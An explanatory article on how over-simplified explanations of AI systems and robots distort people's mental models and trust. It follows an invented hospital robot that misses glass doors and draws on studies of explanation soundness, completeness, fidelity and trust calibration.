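# How over-simplified explanations of AI and robots can erode trust, and how to fit an explanation to its audience

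## Explanations, mental models and trust

An explanation of an AI system or a robot describes what the machine does, how it works, or why it behaved as it did on some occasion. Designers, managers and trainers give explanations, and some machines generate their own. The audience may be a programmer looking for a fault or a visitor who meets a robot in a corridor. Hardly anyone wants or could use every detail about the machine, so explainers simplify.

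The harm from simplifying an explanation tends to show up late. People use what they have heard about a machine to predict what it will do next, and if the explanation left out something important, they will confidently make bad predictions. When they then see the machine fail, they may decide that it is worse than it really is, or that whoever explained it misled them. A neat explanation can also lead people to trust a machine more than they should.

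In an invented example used throughout, a hospital buys a wheeled robot to carry linen, meals and medicines between wards. The robot detects obstacles with a laser scanner, which often fails to register glass doors. At the training session, the only thing staff hear about obstacles is "it stops for anything in its way". This is true for people, beds, trolleys and wooden doors.

### How an explanation becomes a prediction

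Listeners add what they keep from an explanation to their mental model of the system. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a mental model as an internal representation that people build by using a system, influenced by what they already knew and expected. People then use it to predict what the system will do and decide how to act. The researchers complain that others in the field use the term loosely. As an example of a serious mistake, they describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent, an AI program that reads and edits a programmer's files, cannot read files named in .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to skip. A programmer who acts on that belief may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company.

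A nurse in the hospital reasons the same way. Her trainer told her that the robot stops for anything in its way, so she concludes that it will stop for a closed glass door and that she can turn her back on it. Her reasoning is valid, but what the trainer told her is false.

Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, reduce a mental model of this sort to a function, m: x → {T, F}, which records whether the person trusts the system to get each input x right. They were writing about AI advisers, but the notation fits a robot equally well. The nurse's m returns T for every input. An accurate one would return F for closed glass doors, and she could then prop the door open before the robot arrives. Real mental models are less accurate because people form them from limited contact with the system.

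The hospital probably couldn't avoid the problem by explaining nothing. In *Explainable Agents and Robots*, a review of 62 papers, Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) warn that people who get no explanation of a robot's behaviour make one up, usually by attributing beliefs and intentions to the robot. A robot's appearance may also affect these guesses. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) starts from the problem that people misjudge what a robot can perceive and so mispredict what it will do. It found strong anthropomorphism at every level of human likeness tested. In the experiments behind *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Staff who have watched the robot stop for a toddler and a dropped slipper will presumably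 think it can see glass too.

An explanation also has to connect to something the listener already knows. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models this as a search. The explainer knows a network of N concepts, K of which the listener also knows, and tries them one by one until finding a shared concept with a path to the new idea. In the simplest version, where every concept connects to every other, the expected number of tries is N/(K + 1). With 100 concepts, that is 50 tries if one is shared and 10 if nine are. Even when both sides are honest, motivated and share some knowledge, they may reasonably give up before the search succeeds. The listener can then only take the idea on trust, which Truong and colleagues regard as an inferior substitute because someone who only trusts a claim cannot adapt it to a new case. The model simplifies a great deal (its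 listener accepts a chain of reasoning of any length), but it explains why short training sessions produce slogans.

### Knowing how it works and knowing where it fails

Researchers commonly divide mental models into functional ones, which cover what a system does and how to use it, and structural ones, which cover how it works inside. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that some also describe people as understanding AI by analogy or as something like a person.

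Structural knowledge is not necessarily the better kind. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also described how it generates and filters its suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. The second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, yet they accepted more of the faulty suggestions and handed in letters with more errors. Rismani and colleagues suspect overtrust, and the longer video contained nothing obviously useful for catching a misspelling. The sample was small, however, and an eight-person pilot had suggested the opposite result. The second group also had fewer native English speakers,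 though a check for language background did not account for the result.

Knowing how a system fails has proved more helpful. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers rigged AI players in a combat game to stop attacking under unusual conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the AI's own side had an odd number of marines. Participants with better mental models made better choices about when to switch the AI on. They could also work around the flaw, for instance by luring enemies out of the quadrant before the AI took over. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that an explanation helps people decide when to rely on a system if it improves the specific predictions they have to make, and that a general sense of understanding can do harm.

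### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to depend on a system in the expectation that it will perform. The standard treatment, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is the behaviour of following or using what the system offers. In this account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes an intention, but the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. For example, a porter who trusts the delivery robot may carry a blood sample himself because loading the robot takes too long. A colleague who distrusts the robot may still use it all night because nobody else is on shift.

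People's trust in AI doesn't always match their reliance on it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, which was easy to reach and let them ask questions anonymously. Making the AI more accurate or explaining it better might do little to reduce this kind of overreliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI but not how much they trusted it.

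Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, so the hospital robot is untrustworthy near glass regardless of how anyone feels about it. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) distinguish trustworthiness from the user's subjective trust. They note that policy documents, such as the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, concern trustworthiness, while user studies mostly measure subjective trust.

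Trust in an explanation is separate from trust in the robot it describes. A nurse who is told that the robot often misses glass doors, and who trusts that explanation, will therefore have little trust in the robot near glass doors. Studies seldom measure trust in the explanation. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) surveyed 21 studies and found that 15 measured trust in the model, but only three of the 17 that gave participants explanations measured trust in those explanations. This matters for any study of failure because a collision could reduce trust in the robot, in the trainer's explanation of it, or in both, and a single trust score doesn't show which.

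Other confusions in measuring trust are common. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes two experiments that were both meant to measure trust but measured substantially different things. Careful wording may not solve the problem. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues had 418 people in Britain judge an AI's readings of skin lesions. After each case, they asked participants how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. Answers to the three questions were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so much of what a questionnaire about trust measures may be people's guesses about accuracy.

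### Calibrated trust

People need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the system performs, rather than more trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) observes that many studies assume explanations should raise trust, and so neglect the other use of explanations, which is to show people when an output is wrong.

*CRiDiT* (2026) presents a testbed for measuring trust calibration while people use a system. It defines the mismatch as Δ = H − M, where H is an estimate of the person's trust at a given moment and M is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. Trust counts as calibrated if Δ stays within a chosen threshold of zero. A Δ further above zero is over-trust, and one further below is under-trust. Designers should set a lower threshold where the stakes are higher.

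Lee and See link over-trust to misuse and under-trust, which they call distrust, to disuse. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Blanket warnings risk causing disuse. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, lowering trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether instead of using it with better judgment. For example, ward staff who are told that the robot is unreliable may go back to pushing trolleys.

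Trust can match a robot's average reliability and still be too high in a particular situation. Suppose the robot stops for 98 of every 100 obstacles, and the staff expect about that. If both failures involve glass, a nurse at a glass door still trusts the robot far too much. The staff's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution when it distinguishes between levels of capability, and high specificity when it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine. The staff need to trust the robot less at glass doors and more again in the corridor beyond.

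Haritz and colleagues argue that to trust a system appropriately, people need a sufficiently accurate mental model of it: what it can do, under what conditions it tends to succeed, and where it fails. People could learn from experience instead, but it teaches them little unless they find out whether the system was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to follow the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, participants followed the always-wrong chatbot 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. In the hospital, staff get feedback about glass doors only from a collision,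 so until one happens they have to rely on the explanation.

### Explaining an output and explaining an activity

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems, mostly learned models, understandable to people. A typical problem is to find which parts of an input led a model to a particular output, such as which pixels of a photograph led it to label a mole as melanoma.

Robots raise a different sort of question, such as why one took the east corridor, waited by the lifts for four minutes, and then abandoned the pharmacy run. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) gave the name "explainable agency" to an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them, including its plans and changes of plan. Anjomshoae and colleagues call this goal-driven XAI, as opposed to data-driven XAI.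 Langley and colleagues think that explaining a long stretch of activity afterwards is far harder than explaining single choices as they arise.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) formalise the contrast in *From Features to Actions*. For an agent, the thing to be explained is a trajectory, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where each s is the agent's internal state, a is an action it took, and o is what it then observed. They tried standard XAI methods, which score the influence of each input, on software agents doing tasks such as airline customer service. Across many runs, the scores could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success, but they could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a given run. Checking each run's logs against a list of possible faults worked better. For example, it showed that agents had lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed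 runs as in successful ones.

Explaining a collision can require an account of both a single output and the robot's trajectory. The robot hit the glass door because its scanner registered no obstacle, but it was heading that way because a bed blocked its usual route and it replanned. A one-sentence explanation of the robot's behaviour has to compress all of this, so it can go wrong in many more ways than a one-sentence explanation of a label on a photograph.

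### When is an explanation over-simplified?

An explanation is over-simplified when its omissions or falsehoods lead its audience to wrong predictions that matter to them, so length is a poor guide. "It stops for people and trolleys, but hold glass doors open for it" is nearly as short as the original sentence and leaves out almost everything about the robot, yet a nurse who knows only this will predict its behaviour well where it matters. A twenty-minute lecture on motors, batteries and route planning would be over-simplified if it never mentioned glass. Brief accounts can also help real users. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports studies with 225 participants and three kinds of task, in which people who received descriptions of how a model performs on particular groups of cases got better at correcting its failures and at relying on it when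 it was more accurate than they were.

The trainer's sentence is false, a defect of soundness, so someone who knows the robot might object. The hospital could replace it with "it stops for people, beds and trolleys", which is true but incomplete. If staff generalise from beds to glass, as people tend to, the new sentence will lead to the same collision, and its flaw will be harder to catch. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined how people respond to flawed reasoning in an AI's explanation of its verdict. When the verdict was correct, participants missed the flaw and reported high trust or agreement in 42% of cases where a step was missing, compared with 11% where the reasoning contradicted itself and 9% where it contained something made up. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 35%, 14% and 12%.

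By this definition, whether an explanation is over-simplified also depends on its audience. A patient who only sees the robot on a ward without glass doors loses nothing by believing that it stops for everything, but the same belief is a problem for the night porter, whose route runs through the glazed entrance hall.

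## What simplifying takes out of an explanation

The hospital's trainer can shorten her account of how the robot detects obstacles in two ways. She can leave parts out, for instance by saying that the robot stops for people, beds and trolleys without mentioning doors. Or she can replace the real process with a simpler one, for instance by saying that the robot "looks where it's going". This is easier to understand, but it implies that the robot has eyes and would notice a glass door by its handle. The robot's scanner actually sends out laser pulses and times their return, and because most of a pulse goes straight through glass, a closed glass door may produce no signal at all.

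*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) names these two losses using terms from formal logic. Leaving things out reduces completeness, which is how much of the system an explanation covers. Replacing the real process with a simpler one reduces soundness, which is the extent to which each part of the explanation is true of the system. A designer can reduce one without reducing the other. If a music service picks a song because of 15 similar listeners but shows the user only five of them, its explanation is true but incomplete. If the service adds up weighted scores but describes this as a set of if-then rules, its explanation is unsound, however much it covers.

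In ordinary speech, an explanation that becomes less complete often becomes less sound too. Suppose the trainer starts from the true sentence "it stops for anything in its way, except that it often misses glass doors" and cuts everything after the comma. She has only left something out, but the remaining sentence is false. Dropping an exception from a general rule, as many slogans do, makes the rule unsound as well as incomplete, whereas dropping an item from a list only makes the list incomplete.

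### Ninety-nine per cent right

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a simplified account predicts what the system really does. If e(x) is what the account predicts in case x, and b(x) is what the system does, then over n cases:

fidelity = (number of cases in which e(x) = b(x)) / n

(Kulesza and colleagues use the word more loosely, for soundness and completeness taken together.)

Suppose the hospital's robot meets 1,000 obstacles. It stops at 975 of the 980 ordinary ones and at 15 of the 20 that are closed glass doors. The rule "it stops for anything" matches what the robot did in 990 of the 1,000 cases, a fidelity of 99%, but at glass doors its fidelity is only 75%. A nurse who relies on the rule is about 49 times as likely to be wrong at a glass door as at any other obstacle.

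This barely affects the overall figure. If the robot had driven into all 20 glass doors, the rule's fidelity would still have been 97.5%. The figure also depends on whose encounters are counted. For a night porter who meets the robot at a glass door half the time, the same rule has a fidelity of about 87%.

The explanation with higher fidelity can be the worse one to give. Suppose the trainer says "it can't see glass", and staff now expect the robot to stop for everything except glass doors. This rule is right in the same 975 ordinary cases as the slogan, but at glass doors it is right only in the five cases where the robot failed to stop. Its fidelity is 98%, a point below the slogan's. It is still much better to tell a nurse the new rule, because the two kinds of mistake are not equally bad. Staff who believe the slogan get five collisions, while staff who believe the new rule hold open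 20 doors, 15 of them needlessly. If C is the harm of a collision and c is the burden of holding a door, the new rule is better whenever 5C > 20c, that is, whenever a collision is more than four times as bad as holding a door.

XAI researchers face a similar problem, because they often explain one model by building a second, simpler one. One well-known method, LIME, takes a single input, such as a loan application, makes many slightly altered copies, and records how the original model classifies each of them. It then fits a simple linear equation to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real application. Fleisher (2022) explains in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that the equation is locally faithful if it classifies those nearby copies as the original model does. It may be badly wrong about inputs that differ more from the application. In *SIDEs*,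 Sullivan (2024) cites accuracy tests in which the best method of this general kind only approached 85% agreement with the model it was meant to explain.

Sullivan also points out that matching outputs is not enough, because people usually want the reasons for a decision, and a second model can produce the same outputs for different reasons. She describes a further check, called elimination, which removes from the features X behind a decision any set Y that the explanation implies is irrelevant, then tests whether the decision stays the same: b(X − Y) = b(X). She knew of no experimental test in XAI that did this. The hospital could do a rough version in an afternoon. "It stops for anything in its way" implies that the obstacle's material is irrelevant, so the trainer could send the robot toward a wooden door and then, several times, toward a glass one. A few trials would probably expose a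 fault that is easy to miss in a log of 1,000 encounters.

### An experiment with a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues studied how each kind of simplification affects people. They recruited 17 participants aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, and played each of them up to eight songs picked by a prototype recommender. The program first took five artists named by the participant and found the 15 people, out of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, whose listening best matched those artists. It added other artists those users played, then chose songs by these artists using 100 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of tests on a song's features, such as its loudness or tempo, that leads to a result. Each tree was trained on a different random selection of songs, and the program combined their results, a technique called bagging.

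Participants got explanations on paper, and the researchers varied soundness by changing the sheet that explained why the computer had chosen a song. The soundest version described the 100 trees and showed a few of them. A less sound version showed a single tree trained to imitate the output of all 100. The least sound version showed a stump, a tree with only one test, so the computer might appear to have picked a song purely for its danceability. The researchers varied completeness by changing how much other information participants saw.

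| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Certainty score | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High | Low | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low | High | One-feature stump | 15 | Yes | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the computer had recommended it. The team scored mental models by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The group with high soundness and high completeness had three of the top four scores, and only its members correctly described how the program chose songs. Most of the medium group scored near the bottom, as did the group with high soundness and low completeness. The team had expected the fullest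 and soundest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best.

Completeness seems to have helped participants' understanding most. Participants in the two high-completeness groups named more of the features the program used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3). Soundness without completeness mostly left people puzzled. Those who saw the sheets about the 100 trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the rest.

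No participant had a perfect mental model of the program. At some point, all of them assumed it had information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had a complete list of the features it could use. One had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer knew the lyrics. The trainer who hopes that staff will notice what she hasn't said will probably be disappointed. Listeners fill gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions, and these participants did so even when the list was complete.

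The researchers also asked whether the effort had been worthwhile, and weighed the answers against ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The stump group was the most positive by this measure, scoring more than three times as high as the medium group or the group with high soundness and low completeness.

Trust showed the opposite pattern. Participants rated how accurate the explanations were and whether they included everything important, and the researchers added the two ratings into a trust score out of 42. The three lowest scores all came from the stump group, while most people in the group with high soundness and high completeness gave high scores. One member of the stump group, whose sheets repeatedly mentioned loudness, said "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that".

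The stump group were right that their explanations were unsound, but they also rated them as incomplete, even though the explanations were among the most complete in the study. Across all participants, ratings for accuracy and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points out of 21. People who notice one kind of fault in an explanation may mark down the whole thing. If so, a nurse who finds out that the robot doesn't stop for everything might also doubt what the trainer told her about its battery.

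Kulesza and colleagues recommend explanations that are both sound and complete. For users who won't tolerate those, the researchers suggest reducing soundness and keeping completeness, since that makes the explanations seem more worth the effort. Their own findings make this look risky, because the people who found the explanations most worthwhile also included those who believed them least. The approach may be acceptable for a music player, but it is harder to recommend for a machine that can knock someone over.

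These results come from groups of four or five people, so one unusual participant could have shifted any of them, and the researchers themselves call the study qualitative. Their trust score covers the explanations but not the recommender. They did not vary how often the recommender failed, and a bad song does little harm anyway. No group received explanations that were low in both soundness and completeness. The paper warns about oversimplified explanations in commercial products, but the evidence for this comes from the stump group. That group also had a flow chart, certainty scores and 15 similar listeners to look at, whereas the hospital's staff got one sentence of explanation.

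### Larger studies

Two larger studies each address part of the same question. In the first, *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people spent five days using an internet radio station that they could adjust to their taste. Everyone learned how to operate it. About half spent another 15 minutes learning how it chose songs, including how it determined that two artists were similar and where it got the words it used to describe them. This group did better on a test of understanding both straight afterwards and five days later, and reported no more mental effort than the others.

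The people who had not had the extra lesson understood the station no better after using it for five days. Their confidence still rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, about the same level as the group who had the lesson, so people apparently stop noticing after a while that an explanation was thin.

These results seem to support explaining a system's inner workings more than the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues did, where a longer video was associated with more errors. But the radio station lesson was more relevant to its task than the video was. Someone who knew how the station compared artists could work out that a specific word like "Merseybeat" would steer it better than a common one like "oldies". Even so, sounder mental models did not make people more satisfied with the music, although those whose understanding improved most during the five days found the effort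 more worthwhile. The radio experiment did not measure trust.

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied omission by itself. They used a logical reasoning program that detects events such as illegal fishing and can produce a full proof of each conclusion. They shortened the proofs by cutting up to three things: trivial logical steps, the rules that connect the facts to the conclusion, and background knowledge. None of these cuts makes an explanation false. Online participants, 111 after careless responses were discarded, compared shorter and longer explanations side by side. Five people from the defence industry did the same exercise.

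Participants generally rated the longer explanation higher and seemed to value its connecting rules most. One of the defence experts needed the program's definition of illegal fishing activities, which did not require any fish. But restoring the trivial logical steps made no significant difference to the ratings, and participants saw little point in adding "35 degrees Celsius is greater than 24 and 25 degrees Celsius" to an explanation of a heatwave.

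Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people liked, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. The side-by-side format also makes omissions much easier to spot than they are in the hospital, where staff hear only one version.

### In defence of useful falsehoods

Several philosophers of science would disagree that an explanation should include as much of the truth as its audience can handle, because science itself depends on statements that scientists know to be false. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin calls these statements "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they are central to scientific understanding, provided that the theory as a whole stays tethered to the facts.

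The usual example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure p and volume V to its temperature T and the amount of gas n (R is a constant). The law treats gas molecules as if they did not interact with each other, which they do. Physicists have a more accurate equation that allows for this:

pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

Here N is the number of molecules, k is another constant, and B, C, D and so on depend on the forces between the molecules. If the gas is thin enough, each term after the 1 is tiny, and dropping them all leaves the ideal gas law. The law is false, but for a gas that thin it gives almost the same answer as the full equation.

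Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that scientists often *ought* to use the simple law even when they can handle the long equation, because the extra detail hides the pattern they are trying to understand. She also draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that listeners assume whatever a speaker mentions is relevant. If people are shown the long equation, they will wonder what the additional terms are for. Similarly, if a trainer spends as long on the robot's battery chemistry as on glass doors, her audience has reason to think that both matter to them.

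Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that idealisations, which are deliberately false assumptions, help people understand things because they are false. For example, biologists explain cooperation with models that leave out genetics and assume that successful strategies spread. Adding genetics would make the model more accurate about any one species, but the model would no longer show the pattern that bacteria and governments have in common. Potochnik's *Idealization and Many Aims* even allows researchers to idealise factors that make a difference, if those factors are unimportant to their immediate interests.

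Other philosophers reply that an explanation has to be true, or approximately true, and that its false parts are at most a convenience. The dispute is less important for the hospital than it sounds, because neither side would defend a simple account that is badly wrong about what its audience wants to understand. Potochnik agrees that explanations need to meet some standard of accuracy, and her opponents agree that idealisations are useful.

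Fleisher uses these ideas to defend XAI. Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin object that a method like LIME explains a complicated model with an equation that works nothing like the model and sometimes gives a different output. In their view, users get a rationalisation and only think they understand. Fleisher answers that the same objection would apply to the gas law. LIME's equation is simple enough to follow, concentrates on the patterns users care about, and shows which features it treats as unimportant, for example by greying out parts of a photograph. In one well-known case, LIME's linear equation was a false description of a program that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies, but it still revealed that the program was really detecting snow.

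Fleisher concedes that different XAI methods often give different explanations of the same decision, that some are easy to manipulate, and that successful uses may be rare at the moment. He claims only that there is no objection in principle. Sullivan replies that he shows what these methods aim to do, but not that they do it, and in her own analysis she finds that LIME and its main rivals often fail.

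### When a falsehood is harmless

The gas law and the hospital's slogan are both false, so something else must be wrong with the slogan. Sullivan compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save on computing, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms and too little on motorways, which distorted something people were using the model to find out. The assumption was later abandoned.

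The first condition is that the falsehood must not matter for the audience's purpose. An explanation can meet this condition for one purpose but not for another. Suppose a bank's program turns down a loan mainly because of the applicant's gender, and the bank tells her that paying off some debt would reverse the decision. This may be good advice, but it is deceptive as an explanation of why she was refused. Sullivan thinks that whoever gives such advice should make clear whether it is meant as advice or as an explanation.

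The second condition is that the audience knows the explanation's limits. Sullivan attributes much of the gas law's success to its users generally knowing enough physics to see where it idealises. They won't apply it at high pressure. Fleisher's defence of LIME similarly relies on competent users, whom he expects to recognise an obviously false value as a signal that the factor doesn't matter. Passengers on the London Underground can likewise use a map that straightens out the tunnels, as long as they don't measure anything on it.

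People keep explanations and later use them for other purposes, so knowing the limits of a falsehood can matter even when it makes no difference to their current purpose. For example, the slogan is harmless to a patient on a ward without glass doors until the hospital discharges him and he leaves through the glazed entrance hall as the robot approaches from behind the door.

For a nurse, the slogan fails on both counts. It is wrong about what she needs to know and, unlike a gas whose molecules ignore each other, it doesn't sound like an idealisation. "It can't see glass" is also false, since the robot stopped at 15 of the 20 glass doors, but believing it only leads her to make an occasional unnecessary trip to hold one open. Its limits still need to be stated, because a nurse who sees the robot stop at a glass door three times in a row experiences an expectation violation, a mismatch between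 what she expected of the machine and what it did. Although the surprise is pleasant, she may well decide that the trainer was wrong and stop holding doors open.

The trainer could say, "Treat it as if it can't see glass. Sometimes it will stop, but don't count on it." This takes a few seconds longer to say than the original slogan, but people should still believe it after a week in which the robot happens to stop at the glass doors. A technician who has to decide whether to replace the scanner would need the 75% figure.

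## How a failure turns into lost trust

Suppose the trainer never adds that warning. A nurse who has heard only that the robot "stops for anything in its way" watches it drive a tray of medicines into a closed glass door. She expected it to stop, so she will probably first suspect that the robot was badly built or that the trainer didn't understand it. The night porter sees the same collision, but a technician had told him about the glass, so he isn't surprised and goes to clean up.

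This can happen even if both of them are reasonable. A collision is a strong reason to distrust the robot for someone who was told it never hits anything, but only a weak one for someone who was told it has trouble with glass.

### One collision, two verdicts

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Let C stand for the robot being competent, in the sense of a sound machine worth keeping. After it hits a glass door, the rule gives:

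P(C | hit) = P(hit | C) × P(C) / [P(hit | C) × P(C) + P(hit | not C) × P(not C)]

The nurse and the porter both start out 90% sure that the robot is competent, and both think an incompetent robot would hit a closed glass door 30% of the time. Based on the slogan, the nurse thinks a competent robot would hit one only 1% of the time. The porter has heard that even a good robot of this type hits one about 25% of the time.

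- Nurse: (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1) = 0.009/0.039, or about 0.23
- Porter: (0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1) = 0.225/0.255, or about 0.88

One collision lowers the nurse's confidence from 90% to 23%, and a second would lower it to 1%. The porter's confidence would still be 86% after two. These numbers are only an illustration, but the porter's expectation matches the robot's record in the earlier example, where it hit 5 of 20 glass doors. His small loss of confidence is therefore about what the collision justifies, and the rest of the nurse's loss comes from the slogan.

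The nurse's trust won't recover easily either. The odds that the robot is competent, meaning the chance that it is divided by the chance that it isn't, start at 9 to 1. A collision divides the nurse's odds by 30, while a successful stop at a glass door multiplies them by only 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4, so the robot needs ten stops in a row to make up for one collision. If it hits a quarter of glass doors, it has about a 6% chance of making ten stops in a row. For the porter, stops and collisions roughly cancel out.

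The porter, though 88% sure that it's a decent robot, still holds the glass door open for it.

People follow Bayes' rule only loosely. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found that automation failures changed people's trust more than successes did. This fits the example, since anyone who expects a machine to work learns more from a failure than from a success. But the study also found signs of outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out, and of a contrast effect, which is judging an event against what came just before. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) also found that a severe robot failure reduced trust more if the previous failure had been mild.

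### How much of the damage is surprise?

In the Bayes example, the collision hurts the nurse's trust because it surprises her. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, looked for this link between surprise and lost trust in an online experiment. They asked 218 people to read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk and rate each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. An algorithm gave its own rating first, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

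After each applicant, participants reported on five-point scales how unexpected they found the algorithm's rating and how much they trusted the algorithm. Wrong ratings raised average unexpectedness from 2.74 to 3.36 and lowered trust from 2.97 to 2.53. The average gap between participants' ratings and the algorithm's grew from about 15 points to 27, so people noticed that something was wrong.

The researchers then estimated how much of the lost trust was due to surprise. Errors lowered trust by 0.44 points, but when the analysis adjusted for how unexpected each rating was, the remaining effect was about 0.01. Surprise explained less of people's behavior, accounting for about 5 of the 12 extra points by which they moved away from wrong ratings.

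This is good evidence that surprise and lost trust go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. The researchers controlled the errors but only measured the surprise. Participants answered one question about surprise and one about trust at the same time, so annoyance at a rating could easily have affected both answers. Hunsicker and colleagues had also planned to treat the algorithm's perceived competence as the link between errors and lost trust, and replaced it with surprise while writing the paper. They disclose the change and give sensible reasons for it, but it makes the result a weaker test of the role of surprise.

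Also, the participants' surprise came from reading the CVs, not from an explanation. They could see for themselves that a 20-something with good grades and fluent English deserved better. The nurse has only the slogan and nothing equivalent to a CV.

### Looking for a reason

Surprise can also make people pay more attention to explanations. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, took this idea partly from an incident in a university class. Some students found they had lower homework grades than classmates graded by a different teaching assistant. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but were upset again when the instructor announced the original and adjusted grades.

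Kizilcec tested something similar on 103 people taking an online course. Each had written an essay, graded it, and submitted it for other learners to grade. Software combined the peer grades and adjusted them for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly varied how much learners read about this when they got their final grade:

- Low detail: one sentence saying that the grade came from their peers.
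- Medium detail: an explanation that the software had adjusted the grade for peers' bias and accuracy, with the name of the statistical method.
- High detail: the same explanation, plus the individual peer grades and how the software had adjusted them.

Learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a learner's expectations as violated if the essay's grade was more than two points below the grade the learner had given it.

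| Detail | Average trust, grade lower than expected | Average trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With low detail, disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others did. With medium detail the gap disappeared, and with high detail it came back. Kizilcec suggests that the extra detail may have confused people, or that the individual grades may have drawn attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to the disappointing result. Learners given high detail did say they understood the grading less well than those given medium detail, which fits the first explanation. In either case, a hospital manager should probably hesitate to answer an angry nurse with a printout of the scanner's readings.

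The disappearing gap is a little less impressive than it looks, because it closed partly through lower trust among satisfied learners. Trust was 0.70 higher with medium detail than with low among disappointed learners, but 0.48 lower among satisfied ones. Kizilcec reports that detail had no effect on satisfied learners, which may be right, but with a sample of 103 split into six groups, chance could have affected the results considerably.

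A bigger limitation is that Kizilcec did not randomly assign which learners would be disappointed. That depended on how generously they had graded their own essays. Learners who overrate their essays may also be quicker to suspect graders of bias, or worse at judging a fair grade, and might have trusted the system less whatever grade they received. The system's grades may well have been right, too. People can lose trust in a machine because their own expectations were wrong, and that problem needs a different remedy from a robot that hits doors.

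It's also unclear what anyone learned from the medium explanation. Few learners can have understood much of "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". But they could understand that the software corrected for harsh graders, which is a reason to feel fairly treated. Kizilcec suspects that an explanation may have to present the procedure as fair to have this effect.

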